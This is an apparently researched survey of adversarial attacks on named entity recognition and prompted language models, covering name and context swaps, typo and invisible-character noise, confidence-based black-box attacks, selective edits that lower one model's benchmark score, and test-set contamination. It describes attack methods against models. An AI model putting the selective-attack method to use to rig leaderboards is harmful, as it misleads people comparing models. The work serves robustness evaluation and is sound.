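Named entity recognition is the task of finding the names in a text and sorting them into types such as people, places and organizations. A model does this by labeling every word. The example below comes from *Breaking BERT* (Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij, 2021). B marks the first word of a name, I marks its later words, O marks words outside any name, and LOC stands for location.

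| The | Republic | of | China | bought | flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | B-LOC | I-LOC | I-LOC | O | O |

An attacker who edits "Tokyo is the capital of Japan" has to preserve six correct labels, one for each word, instead of one for the whole sentence, but can change what the sentence means. Replacing "Japan" with "China" makes the sentence false, but the last word still names a place. In a question-answering passage, the same swap could make the expected answer incorrect.

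Attackers can also leave the names alone and edit the words around them. This usually preserves the labels, but not always. *Context-aware Adversarial Attack on Named Entity Recognition* (Chen, Neves and Solorio, 2023) gives an example in which the word "rackets" shows that "Wilson" is a company. Replacing "rackets" with "guidance" makes Wilson a person, so a model is right to change its label.

Most words are not part of a name, so a model could label most of them correctly without finding a single name. Researchers therefore report F1, which combines precision (the share of the names the model marks that are correct) and recall (the share of the true names that it finds):

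F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a text contains ten names and a model marks eight, six of them correctly, its precision is 75%, its recall is 60% and its F1 score is 67%. A name usually counts as correct only if its boundaries and type are both right. Marking only "China" in the example above would therefore lower both precision and recall.

### RockNER and OntoRock

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *RockNER*, described an automatic way to make both kinds of edit. They applied it to OntoNotes, a large collection of annotated texts, and called the resulting benchmark OntoRock. The method replaces names as follows:

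1. **Link.** A program matches each name to its entry in Wikidata, a public database of people, places and things. "Beijing" leads to the entry for the Chinese capital.
2. **Classify.** Wikidata gives the entry's fine-grained class, in this case "big city".
3. **Collect.** The program retrieves other members of the class, such as the Italian city of Bari.
4. **Filter.** It gives each candidate name to the tested models as a sentence of its own, and keeps only names that they label incorrectly.
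5. **Replace.** It swaps each original name for a random one from the same class.

For people, the program instead combines first, middle and last names at random from a Wikidata list. Lin and colleagues curated the classes by hand and removed incorrect links. The method replaced 93% of the names in the test set. In the original names, 68% of the distinct words also appeared in names in the training data, compared with 31% in the new names.

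To change the context, the program hides up to three nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs in a sentence and has BERT rank possible replacements. It uses words ranked between 100th and 200th, which are less expected than the top choices but should still be grammatical. It makes several versions of each sentence, tests the weakest of the evaluated models on them and picks one that lowers that model's performance.

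The weakest model was BLSTM-CRF, a recurrent network trained only on OntoNotes. Its final layer, the CRF, selects the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole sentence. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | Original | New names | New context | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLSTM-CRF | 84.6 | 40.5 | 77.3 | 32.4 |
| spaCy | 87.3 | 43.9 | 81.8 | 40.1 |
| Stanza | 87.9 | 56.1 | 83.0 | 51.7 |
| BERT-CRF | 90.6 | 59.2 | 85.8 | 54.6 |
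| Flair | 90.7 | 59.6 | 86.1 | 55.3 |
| RoBERTa-CRF | 92.4 | 63.4 | 87.2 | 58.5 |

Every model's performance fell far more with new names than with new contexts. Lin and colleagues reason that a model must rely on the context when a name is unfamiliar, and on the name when the context is unusual. They conclude that the models tend to memorize names from the training data and use context too little.

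If models do poorly on new names because they memorized the names in their training data, training on meaningless names should help. Lin and colleagues replaced the letters of names in the training data with random ones, keeping the capitalization. This raised RoBERTa-CRF's F1 score on new names from 63.4 to 66.3 without lowering its score on the original test set. Swapping names between training sentences raised the score on new names to 64.7. Random letters helped most but recovered only a tenth of the 29 points lost on new names.

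### Whether the models memorize names

Lin and colleagues chose new names that the tested models had already failed on in isolation. This weakens their conclusion, because a large drop was likely from the start. RoBERTa-CRF still gave the correct boundaries and type to 63% of the new names when they appeared in sentences. If it had failed on all of them in isolation, this result suggests that the model does use context. The argument is not conclusive, since the paper does not say whether every model had to fail on a name or only some of them.

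The context edits were also much milder, changing fewer than two words per sentence on average. The program chose them to fool BLSTM-CRF, which lost 7.3 points, while the other models lost 4.6 to 5.5. Edits chosen to fool RoBERTa-CRF would probably have hurt it more. The difference between a 29-point and a 5-point loss is therefore partly due to the context attack being weaker.

Lin and colleagues report no human check of the finished sentences, so we don't know how well a person would do on them. Some distinctions may be impossible to make without knowing the name. For example, OntoNotes has one type for countries, cities and states and another for places such as mountains and rivers. A reader who had never heard of Tavira could not tell which type was right in "we drove to Tavira". On OntoRock, RoBERTa-CRF's rate of assigning the first type to places of the second rose by 30 points.

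Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*, measured how well a model can recognize names from the word alone and from the context alone. They trained one BERT model on single words without context. They also took a BERT model trained on full sentences and hid each word in turn during testing. The table gives word-level F1 scores for the models trained on CoNLL-2003, tested on two collections of news and one of Wikipedia text.

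| What BERT could see | CoNLL-2003 | Wikipedia | MUC-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word and context | 92.5 | 75.2 | 96.7 |
| Word only | 80.3 | 58.0 | 76.5 |
| Context only | 51.6 | 52.2 | 73.5 |

The word alone was more informative than its context on CoNLL-2003, the Wikipedia text and MUC-6, though the margin varied widely. About 65% of the name words in CoNLL-2003's test set also appear in its training set, compared with 42% for the Wikipedia text, so memorizing names helps more on CoNLL-2003. In MUC-6, 35% of people's names follow a title such as "Mr.", which makes the context more useful. The context-only scores may also be too low, because no words were hidden when BERT was trained for the task.

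The researchers then showed people 200 sentences in which a recurrent network had failed to label a hidden word from the context. The most common answer among three annotators was correct for 23.5% of the sentences and wrong for 55.5%, and the rest had no single most common answer. For example, the annotators guessed that the missing word in "the granddaughter of ___'s Fascist dictator Benito Mussolini" was a person, but it was "Italy". These sentences were harder than average because the network had failed on them. Still, they show that context often does not determine the label, and in those cases it is reasonable to rely on the name.

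### Name swaps that do not target a model

Other researchers replaced names without first checking whether models failed on them. In *Entity-Switched Datasets*, Agarwal, Wallace and colleagues (2020) studied whether models recognize names from some countries better than others. They collected 20 common names for each of the 15 most populous countries, with a second set each for China and the United States. They then replaced every person's name in the CoNLL-2003 test set with a single name, repeating this for each name they had collected.

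BERT's F1 score on people's names was 98.2 with the original names. It rose to 99.1 with common American names and 98.6 with Indian ones, but fell to 92.0 with Indonesian names and 89.8 with Vietnamese ones. Precision hardly changed, so the lower scores came mostly from names the model missed. BERT scored 92.3 on a second set of American names, which included Native American and African American names and names that are also place names or ordinary words.

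In another test, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the names of places and organizations as well. Organizations required more care, because a sentence about withdrawing money from the Bank of America makes no sense if a newspaper's name replaces the bank's. The researchers sorted the organizations by hand into groups such as banks, airlines and sports teams, and swapped names only within a group.

Some of the resulting errors clearly show a model failing to use the context. A recurrent network labeled "Hari Bhoomi" as a person although the name followed "the Italian newspaper", and labeled "Hyderabad" as a location in "Bottom team Hyderabad". In both cases, the surrounding words were enough for a reader to choose the right label without knowing the name.

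Srinivasan and Vajjala (2023), in *A Multilingual Evaluation of NER Robustness to Adversarial Inputs*, used simpler edits that also work in German and Hindi. They shuffled names of the same type across the test set, or replaced the names of people and places with ones from Faker, a program that generates fake data. They also changed the context by using a masked language model to replace up to three words per sentence. The table compares their results for English with those of the two earlier studies.

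| Benchmark | Model | New names | Original F1 | F1 after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoRock | BERT-CRF | Names the tested models had failed on | 90.6 | 59.2 |
| OntoRock | Flair | Names the tested models had failed on | 90.7 | 59.6 |
| Entity-switched CoNLL-2003 | BERT | Indian | 94.4 | 91.5 |
| Entity-switched CoNLL-2003 | BERT | Vietnamese | 94.4 | 88.2 |
| Multilingual evaluation, CoNLL-2003 | Flair | Shuffled within the test set | 92 | 89 |
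| Multilingual evaluation, CoNLL-2003 | Flair | Generated by Faker | 92 | 86 |

The losses of 3 to 6 points are much smaller than the 31 points lost on OntoRock. OntoNotes has more entity types to confuse, and Agarwal and colleagues scored individual words instead of whole names, so the studies aren't strictly comparable. But selecting names that the models had already failed on probably explains much of the difference.

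In Srinivasan and Vajjala's tests, changing the context often lowered scores more than changing the names, the opposite of OntoRock's result. In English, new contexts lowered Flair's score to 85. In Hindi, a multilingual BERT model fell from 62 to 52 with new contexts, compared with 55 with shuffled names and 61 with names from Faker. On W-NUT 2017, a set of noisy social media posts, both kinds of name swap raised the score from 60, one to 63 and the other to 64. Whether names or context matter more therefore depends on the data and on how the researchers choose the edits.

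Some of these edits also damaged the text. One changed "spokesman Bala Naidoo told Reuters" to "spokesman Deborah Compagnoni told Watford". This keeps the labels if Watford is the football club, but a reader could easily take it for the town. Another produced "We suspect the these killings are linked to politics".

Srinivasan and Vajjala also trained models on 60% of the altered sentences, which had new names and new contexts, and tested them on the other 40%. Retraining from scratch raised F1 from 82 to 87 in English, 75 to 85 in German and 48 to 58 in Hindi. Scores on the original test sets also rose in German and Hindi, but this may be partly because the altered training sentences came from those test sets.

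### Searching for the worst name or context

Dirkson and colleagues ran a new attack on each model instead of building a static test set. Their context attack adapts TextFooler's synonym swaps to entity recognition. It ranks the words around each name by their effect on that name's labels and leaves other names in the sentence unchanged. Their entity attack draws 50 random names of the same type from the dataset and looks for one that the model mislabels. Both attacks require a minimum sentence similarity of 0.8.

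The table shows the share of correctly labeled names that each attack made BERT get completely wrong.

| Dataset | Context attack | Entity attack |
|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 (news) | 36.3% | 97.5% |
| W-NUT 2017 (social media) | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| NCBI (diseases) | 20.2% | 99.2% |
| BC5CDR (diseases and chemicals) | 38.8% | 99.4% |

The context attack made BERT get another 29% to 52% of the names partly wrong. On the two general datasets, a single replacement, usually within one or two words of the name, was enough in more than 75% of cases. In a separate comparison on CoNLL-2003, removing the importance ranking used to choose which words to replace reduced the rate of complete success from 37.3% to 9.5%. These results support the suspicion that OntoRock's context edits understate how much a model can depend on context.

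The entity attack tries up to 50 replacement names and succeeds if the model mislabels any of them, so its success rate can be much higher than the model's error rate on a single name. Suppose a model mislabels 7% of replacement names and its errors are independent. The chance that it mislabels at least one of 50 names is 1 − 0.93^50, or about 97%. BERT could therefore label more than nine in ten replacement names correctly, and the attack could still succeed almost every time.

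In biomedical text, the attack could replace "clonazepam" with "lorazepam", a different drug that needs the same label. Models trained on scientific text were no more robust than ordinary BERT. SciBERT, which has its own scientific vocabulary, was more vulnerable to the context attack, at 26.4% on NCBI and 45.0% on BC5CDR. BioBERT, which keeps BERT's vocabulary, did about as well as BERT.

Four volunteers with a background in linguistics rated the grammar of original and altered sentences from CoNLL-2003 and BC5CDR on a five-point scale. The context attack lowered their average ratings by 0.4 to 0.7 points, while the entity attack made no significant difference. The volunteers did not check the labels. Dirkson and colleagues found some poor replacements, such as "paddled" for "surfed" in "surfed the Internet", and a village in Tajikistan for "U.S.".

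Chen and colleagues compared ways of choosing which context words to replace, but did not search for the most harmful replacement. They picked words at random, by part of speech, by grammatical connection to a name, by closeness to a name, or by gradient. With five words changed per sentence, BERT's F1 score fell by 10% to 20%. The gradient and random choices did the most damage, so a word's apparent relevance to a name was a poor predictor of the damage from replacing it. Random choices also changed the meaning of sentences more, according to an automatic similarity score. Words proposed by a masked language model did more harm than WordNet synonyms, but nobody checked whether they had changed the correct labels, as the word "guidance" did.

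Name swaps harm some tasks more than others. In *What's in a Name?*, Balasubramanian, Jain and colleagues (2020) tried 50 replacement names per text on a BERT model that finds which words refer to the same person. Its answers stayed the same for only 13% of the texts. The F1 score of a BERT model answering SQuAD questions hardly changed, falling from 82.0 to 81.9 after ten attempts per question.

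### Tests of large language models

Recent tests cover large language models released in 2025 or earlier, which can mark names by writing out the text with labels added. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, report that Llama 3.1 8B reached an F1 score of 93.9 on CoNLL-2003 after training on the task. They also prompted models that had not been trained on the task, using arbitrary symbols in place of the usual labels, and concluded that such models don't rely on memorized pairs of names and labels. But a model that remembers that Beijing is a place can still answer correctly when told to mark places with "B", so the test doesn't show how well a model would handle a name it has never seen.

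*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to make 17 kinds of edit to Wikipedia sentences, with about 100 sentences for each kind. Four annotators per sentence judged whether the edit was fluent and what the correct labels were, a human check that OntoRock lacked. *FLUKE* then measured how far each sentence's F1 score moved in either direction, so an improvement also counted as instability.

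Replacing names and cultural references with ones from regions such as Africa, Central Asia and Oceania changed the scores most, by an average of 22 points for GPT-5, 28 for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and 25 for a trained BERT model. In most cases, however, the models recognized the new names better, so these figures do not measure successful attacks. Changing capital letters, which often signal a name, changed the scores of the five prompted models by 9 to 15 points.

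GPT-5's scores changed by an average of 9.3 points across all the edits and DeepSeek R1's by 13.0, compared with 7.4 for BERT. Part of this may be variation between runs, since a prompted model can give different answers to the same text.

*Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2025) introduces AmBench, a benchmark of about 12,000 real names that are one letter away from the name of a place, organization, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. The surname "Adomite", for example, resembles the mineral adamite. Such names are a harder case that matters when companies use language models to remove personal names from documents. The researchers put each name into five short texts that would make sense for either meaning, such as one about finding "traces of Adomite" at a work site.

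The table shows the share of names that each model recognized as personal. Flair is a conventional entity recognizer.

| Model | Common US first names | Place-like names | Mineral-like names | All ambiguous names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.4% | 87% | 12% | 72% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.6% | 98% | 58% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3% | 97% | 47% | 81% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 99.6% | 98% | 61% | 80% |
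| Flair | 96.5% | 93% | 41% | 83% |

The larger GPT-5 did worse than GPT-5 mini, and the much older Flair did better than most of the 12 language models tested. But the texts were ambiguous by design, and people struggled with them too. A survey tested 204 people on names the models often missed. They recognized 66% of these as personal names, but only 33% of the mineral-like ones. They also mistook 40% of well-known places, minerals and other non-human names for people. Many of the models' misses therefore occurred because they didn't guess that an unfamiliar word might be a name, not because they misunderstood a clear sentence.

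Adding a warning about unusual names and one worked example to the prompt raised recognition from 86% to 92% for GPT-5 mini and from 78% to 95% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The example closely resembled the test items, so a general warning would probably help less. With the warning alone, GPT-5 mini reached 88% and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 82%.

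## The same attacks on language models that answer prompts

Most of the attacks described so far use the target model's probabilities to decide which word to change. A closed commercial chat model may reveal only its written answer, as Formento, Foo and Ng point out in *Confidence Elicitation* (2025).

A prompt also gives the attacker more text to edit, because it may contain an instruction, such as "answer with one letter", and worked examples as well as the question. An attacker who gains access to a shared instruction or example can affect every question the system handles afterwards with one edit, while an edit to a question affects only one answer.

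Gradient-based attacks still work when the attacker has the model's parameters. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a HotFlip-style search on four GPT-2 models (2019) and two small Qwen2.5 models (2024). The search picked positions at random, used the gradient to shortlist 50 replacement tokens for each, and kept the one that raised the loss most. The chosen tokens disrupted all six models more than random tokens at the same positions did. But the largest model has only about 1.5 billion parameters, and the replacements did not have to preserve the text's meaning.

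### Asking the model how confident it is

An attacker who can't see the model's probabilities can prompt it to give a confidence level with its answer. In the method of Formento and colleagues, the attacker submits a text, changes it within the usual constraints and submits it again. If the stated confidence falls, the attacker keeps the change and continues from there.

*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* adapts TextFooler and TextBugger in the same way. Suppose a model answers "B, 90%" to a question and "B, 70%" after one word is removed. That word gets an importance score of 20 points, and the attack tries to replace or misspell the highest-scoring words first.

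A model's stated confidence is a less reliable sign than probability of whether an attack has changed its answer. With two labels, the answer changes when the probability of the correct one falls below 50%, but a chat model can state a confidence of 30% and still give the same answer. The paper therefore treats lower confidence as the attack's goal and counts changed answers separately.

The paper mainly tested Llama 3 8B (2024) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) on three question-answering datasets, one of them medical, with further checks on Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o (both 2024). The attacks lowered average confidence by up to 30% and changed up to 100% of the answers that had been correct. These maximums cover all the paper's attacks, including some that add a string of trigger words to the prompt, so they may overstate the effect of synonyms and typos. Most of the defenses the researchers tried either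 did not help or made things worse.

In *Exploiting Prompt-induced Confidence for Black-Box Attacks on LLMs* (2025), Chen, Tang and Chen found that stated confidence also varied significantly with the phrasing of the prompt, even when the answer stayed the same. They used this variation to find the most vulnerable words, then replaced them. They report a higher success rate and better use of queries on three classification tasks with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3 (both 2024).

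### Using labels only, or examples made for another model

An attacker can also work from the model's answers alone, without confidence scores, as in the label-only attack LBA against GPT-4o mini (2024). Making the examples against a smaller model and submitting them unchanged to the chat model takes fewer queries to the chat model.

AdvGLUE++ (2023) updated AdvGLUE, whose examples had to fool classifiers based on BERT and RoBERTa. It ran attacks such as TextBugger, TextFooler and SememePSO on open chat models, including Alpaca and Vicuna, then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the resulting examples. Both models were vulnerable. PromptBench (2023), also known as PromptRobust, edited the instruction instead of the test item. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), PromptBench found that small changes such as typos could lower performance by roughly 20% to 33% across a range of tasks.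 The models tested in these benchmarks are now about three years old.

Researchers still use AdvGLUE++. *Decomposed Trust* tested Llama 2 (2023) and Qwen2.5 (2024) on the benchmark's sentiment, question-pair and entailment items. Compressing the models by replacing large tables of parameters with products of smaller ones generally made them more robust. But the paper measures robustness by the fall in accuracy from the original items to the altered ones, and a model that guessed at random would show no fall. If compression lowers accuracy on the original items, the compressed models have less accuracy to lose, which may explain part of the apparent gain.

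In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) reused adversarial examples on a newer kind of task, predicting which of two long answers to a question people judge to be better. They collected 1.3 million such judgments and attacked a classifier based on ModernBERT (2024), which was right about 65% of the time. DeepWordBug's misspellings changed its verdict on 25% of the test items, and TextFooler's synonyms on 15.6%. They then gave the altered texts to GPT-4o (2024), which had been right 69.4% of the time on unaltered text.

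DeepWordBug's misspellings lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about seven percentage points (10.7% of its original value), and TextFooler's synonyms lowered it by about two (2.6%). Random guessing would be right half the time, so the misspellings removed over a third of GPT-4o's advantage over guessing. The synonyms had a small effect, similar to that of swapping the order of the two answers, which lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout (both 2025) by about two points each.

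GPT-4o may not have been wrong to change its verdicts. A person comparing two answers might reasonably prefer the one without typos, and Jahan and colleagues do not report asking people to judge the altered pairs again. Grammar had almost no weight in their statistical model of the original human preferences, which suggests that a few typos would rarely change which answer people prefer. But the original answers probably contained fewer errors than DeepWordBug's versions.

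### Character noise

*On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* began as a way to stop students from pasting exam problems into a chat model. A program inserts invisible characters after every visible one. A student sees an ordinary problem, but the model receives single letters separated by the invisible characters, so "the" becomes six tokens.

The test used GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. With one invisible character inserted after each visible one, DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 88.5%, and with three it was still 70.6%. Qwen3 30B (2025), with reasoning switched on, fell from 95.6% to 57.5% with one invisible character and to 2.2% with three. Llama 3 models (2024) had almost no robustness to the noise.

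Splitting words into letters did little of this damage to large models. On clean text split this way, Qwen3 32B scored 93.0%, compared with 95.6% on normal text, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 88.3%, compared with 93.6%. The smallest Qwen3 model's score fell from 58.9% to 24.0%. Large models have apparently learned to recognize words from their separate letters, which BERT could not do with "natuee".

Qwen3 often wrote out a clean version of the problem before solving it. Telling it to remove the noise before solving the problem raised its accuracy from 57.5% to 72.8%. With reasoning off, one worked example raised accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%. The model wrote whole words such as "the" instead of copying one letter at a time, so it seems to have recognized the words before it began rewriting.

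Ordinary typos can be harder to undo than invisible characters, which leave all the original letters in place. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, put one random error into each of 10% of the words in a prompt, by hitting a neighboring key or swapping two letters. The table gives average accuracy over GSM8K and three sets of questions on reading and common sense.

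| Model | Year | No errors | Neighboring keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 2026 | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 2026 | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2026 | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2024 | 80.4% | 68.0% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 2024 | 58.8% | 47.6% | 45.9% |

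Every model lost accuracy, although nobody had chosen the errors to fool it. Adding fillers such as "um" had almost no effect on the four smaller open models, so longer prompts do not explain their losses. GPT-5.4 did worse with reasoning switched on. The researchers suggest that a long chain of reasoning carries early misreadings forward. But they tested GPT-5.4 on only 100 items per dataset, so a six-point gap between the two settings could be partly due to chance.

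The GSM8K results have a more serious problem, because the program that swapped letters could also alter numbers. If it turns "48" into "84", the question has a different correct answer. The swaps lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on GSM8K from 97% to 82% with reasoning off and from 96% to 73% with it on. In the four open models, swaps turned a correct answer into a wrong one 77% of the time when they changed a number and 33% of the time when they did not. Zhu and colleagues recognize that nobody could recover the original number from the altered text, yet they describe the edits as preserving meaning. Many of the errors they count on GSM8K are therefore not failures of robustness, although swaps in ordinary words also caused many wrong answers.

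Correcting the text first did not reliably help. When Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the prompt before answering, it recovered half the accuracy lost to neighboring-key errors on GSM8K. On a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the same step cut accuracy from 73% to 13%, because the model changed facts the questions depended on. A conventional spelling checker recovered some of the accuracy lost to neighboring-key errors but lowered accuracy further on text with swapped letters.

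A model's accuracy on clean text does not show how well it will handle typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on requests to a digital assistant. Qwen2 7B (2024) was the most accurate on clean requests, at 71.8%, but it lost almost nine times as much accuracy to typos as Qwen2.5 7B, a model of the same size from the same year.

### Edits to legal and reading questions

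*Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues, 2025) applied character-level and word-level edits to legal tasks. The models tested were Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024), a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash (May 2025), Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B (both 2024). One of the benchmarks, LEXam, draws questions from 340 law exams. Gemini was about 24 percentage points more accurate than Llama on average, but the models were vulnerable to the edits in every language group tested. Under attack, their answers varied less from run to run in languages whose sentence structure is close to that of English.

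Such results are hard to interpret for legal questions for two reasons. Accuracy on LEXam was often below 50% even on unaltered text, so an attack has few correct answers to change. Legal meaning can also depend on a single word. Replacing "shall" with "may" would pass many synonym filters, but it turns a duty into a permission, which may change the correct answer.

Models are much more accurate on reading tasks before any attack. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) edits a question without changing its meaning so that the model's answer no longer agrees with the text it was given. The attack, which needs no gradients, had success rates of 10% to 24% on GPT-5-chat and 18% to 25% on GPT-5 nano (both 2025), although these models had answered at least 96% of the original questions correctly. On FaithEval, a harder dataset, the success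 rates against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (2025) were 35% and 47%.

### Attacks that lower one model's score

Attacks on benchmark questions are usually designed to fool any model. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* looks for edits that fool one chosen model without changing its competitors' scores. The researchers tested 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They allowed edits to the question and the instruction but not to the four options, and guided the search with each model's probabilities for the letters A to D.

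Ordinary attacks were already somewhat selective, hurting the targeted model more than others. A BAE attack on Qwen2 7B (2024) cut its accuracy from 74% to 52%. On the same altered questions, Llama 3.1 8B (2024) fell from 69% to 60% and Mistral 7B (2023) from 59% to 51%. Qwen2 dropped from first place to behind Llama and almost level with Mistral.

The researchers then added a constraint that accepts an edit only if the target answers incorrectly and the other models answer correctly. The table shows the results for BAE.

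| Target | Target's accuracy | Accuracy of the other models |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 59% → 46% | Qwen2 7B 74% → 74%, Llama 3.1 8B 69% → 71% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 69% → 59% | Llama 3.2 3B 59% → 60%, Llama 3.2 1B 45% → 45% |
| Qwen2 7B | 74% → 58% | Qwen2 1.5B 58% → 62% |

In the last two rows, a smaller model overtakes a larger one from the same family (all are 2024 models). DeepWordBug's misspellings had less effect than word substitutions in most of these tests. Jahan and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-4o as a judge, so the results don't show whether chat models in general are more vulnerable to typos or to word substitutions.

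BAE often changes the meaning of a text, and the paper reports no human check of the altered questions. The selective constraint provides some protection, because an edit is less likely to have changed the correct answer if the other models still choose the original one. But three models can make the same mistake, and some accepted edits may still have made a question ambiguous.

The researchers also trained a language model to paraphrase the questions. After three rounds of training, its paraphrases lowered the score of Qwen2.5 7B (2024) from 81% to 71%. They could also raise the score, from 81% to 86%, but the same paraphrases lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 16 points.

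Someone who controls the wording of a benchmark could therefore move a model up or down a leaderboard, and the other models' steady scores would make the change hard to notice. Most developers can't control the wording of a public test, so a more common risk is that it favors some models by accident, especially when the test's designers choose questions because a particular model fails them. AdvRACE leaves out word replacement partly for this reason. The paper recommends reporting robustness alongside ordinary scores and regularly replacing the questions with new, randomly chosen ones. A lead of a few points on one fixed wording is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

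### Whether models have seen the test sets

Training data may contain public test sets, which could make a model look more robust than it is. If the model has seen the altered items with their labels, it can recall the answers. Even if it has seen only the originals, it may recognize an altered item and give the answer it remembers, so tests that use a new attack on an old dataset can also overstate robustness.

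Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested the second possibility on eight language models, querying the commercially hosted ones in November 2026. Their edits were crude compared with those of an adversarial attack. They removed every noun, for example, or shuffled the words, which left many items that people could not label. They then measured how much of its advantage over guessing each model kept:

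share kept = (accuracy after the edit − chance) / (accuracy before the edit − chance)

With three labels, chance is 33.3%. A model that falls from 90% to 75% keeps (75 − 33.3)/(90 − 33.3), or about 74%.

The table shows the share that some of the models kept without nouns. ANLI is a collection of entailment items written to fool strong models. The last two columns cover new items that the researchers based on Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026, so none of the models can have seen them. Some imitate MNLI's style, and the others avoid words that give away the label, such as "not" in a contradiction.

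| Model | MNLI | ANLI | New, MNLI style | New, without such cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 63% | 29% | 72% | 47% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% | 75% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% | 53% | 49% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% | 52% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% | 60% | 51% |
| Grok 4.7 | 43% | 38% | 50% | 42% |

Most models kept far more of their performance on MNLI than on ANLI. Memorization doesn't seem to explain this, because they kept just as much on new items in MNLI's style, which they could not have memorized. When the researchers reduced the text to nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not", the models did better on the items without cues, which is good evidence that they were relying on cues in the wording. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, showed little difference between MNLI and ANLI, but it was tested on only 400 items per task.

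The researchers also searched the public training data of OLMo 2, an earlier version of OLMo 3, for long matching phrases. They found the premises of 21% of MNLI items and more than 70% of items in the first two parts of ANLI, probably because ANLI took its premises from Wikipedia. They found only 1% to 4% of long hypotheses, so complete benchmark items were rare in the data. Models did not consistently lose less accuracy on items whose premises appeared in the data.

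This search could miss reworded copies, and the training data of models such as GPT-4o and Grok 4.7 are not public. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also did not test AdvGLUE, so a recent model could still score high on it partly because it memorized the published labels. Newly written items avoid this problem only for a time. The researchers plan to release theirs, and later models may then train on them.
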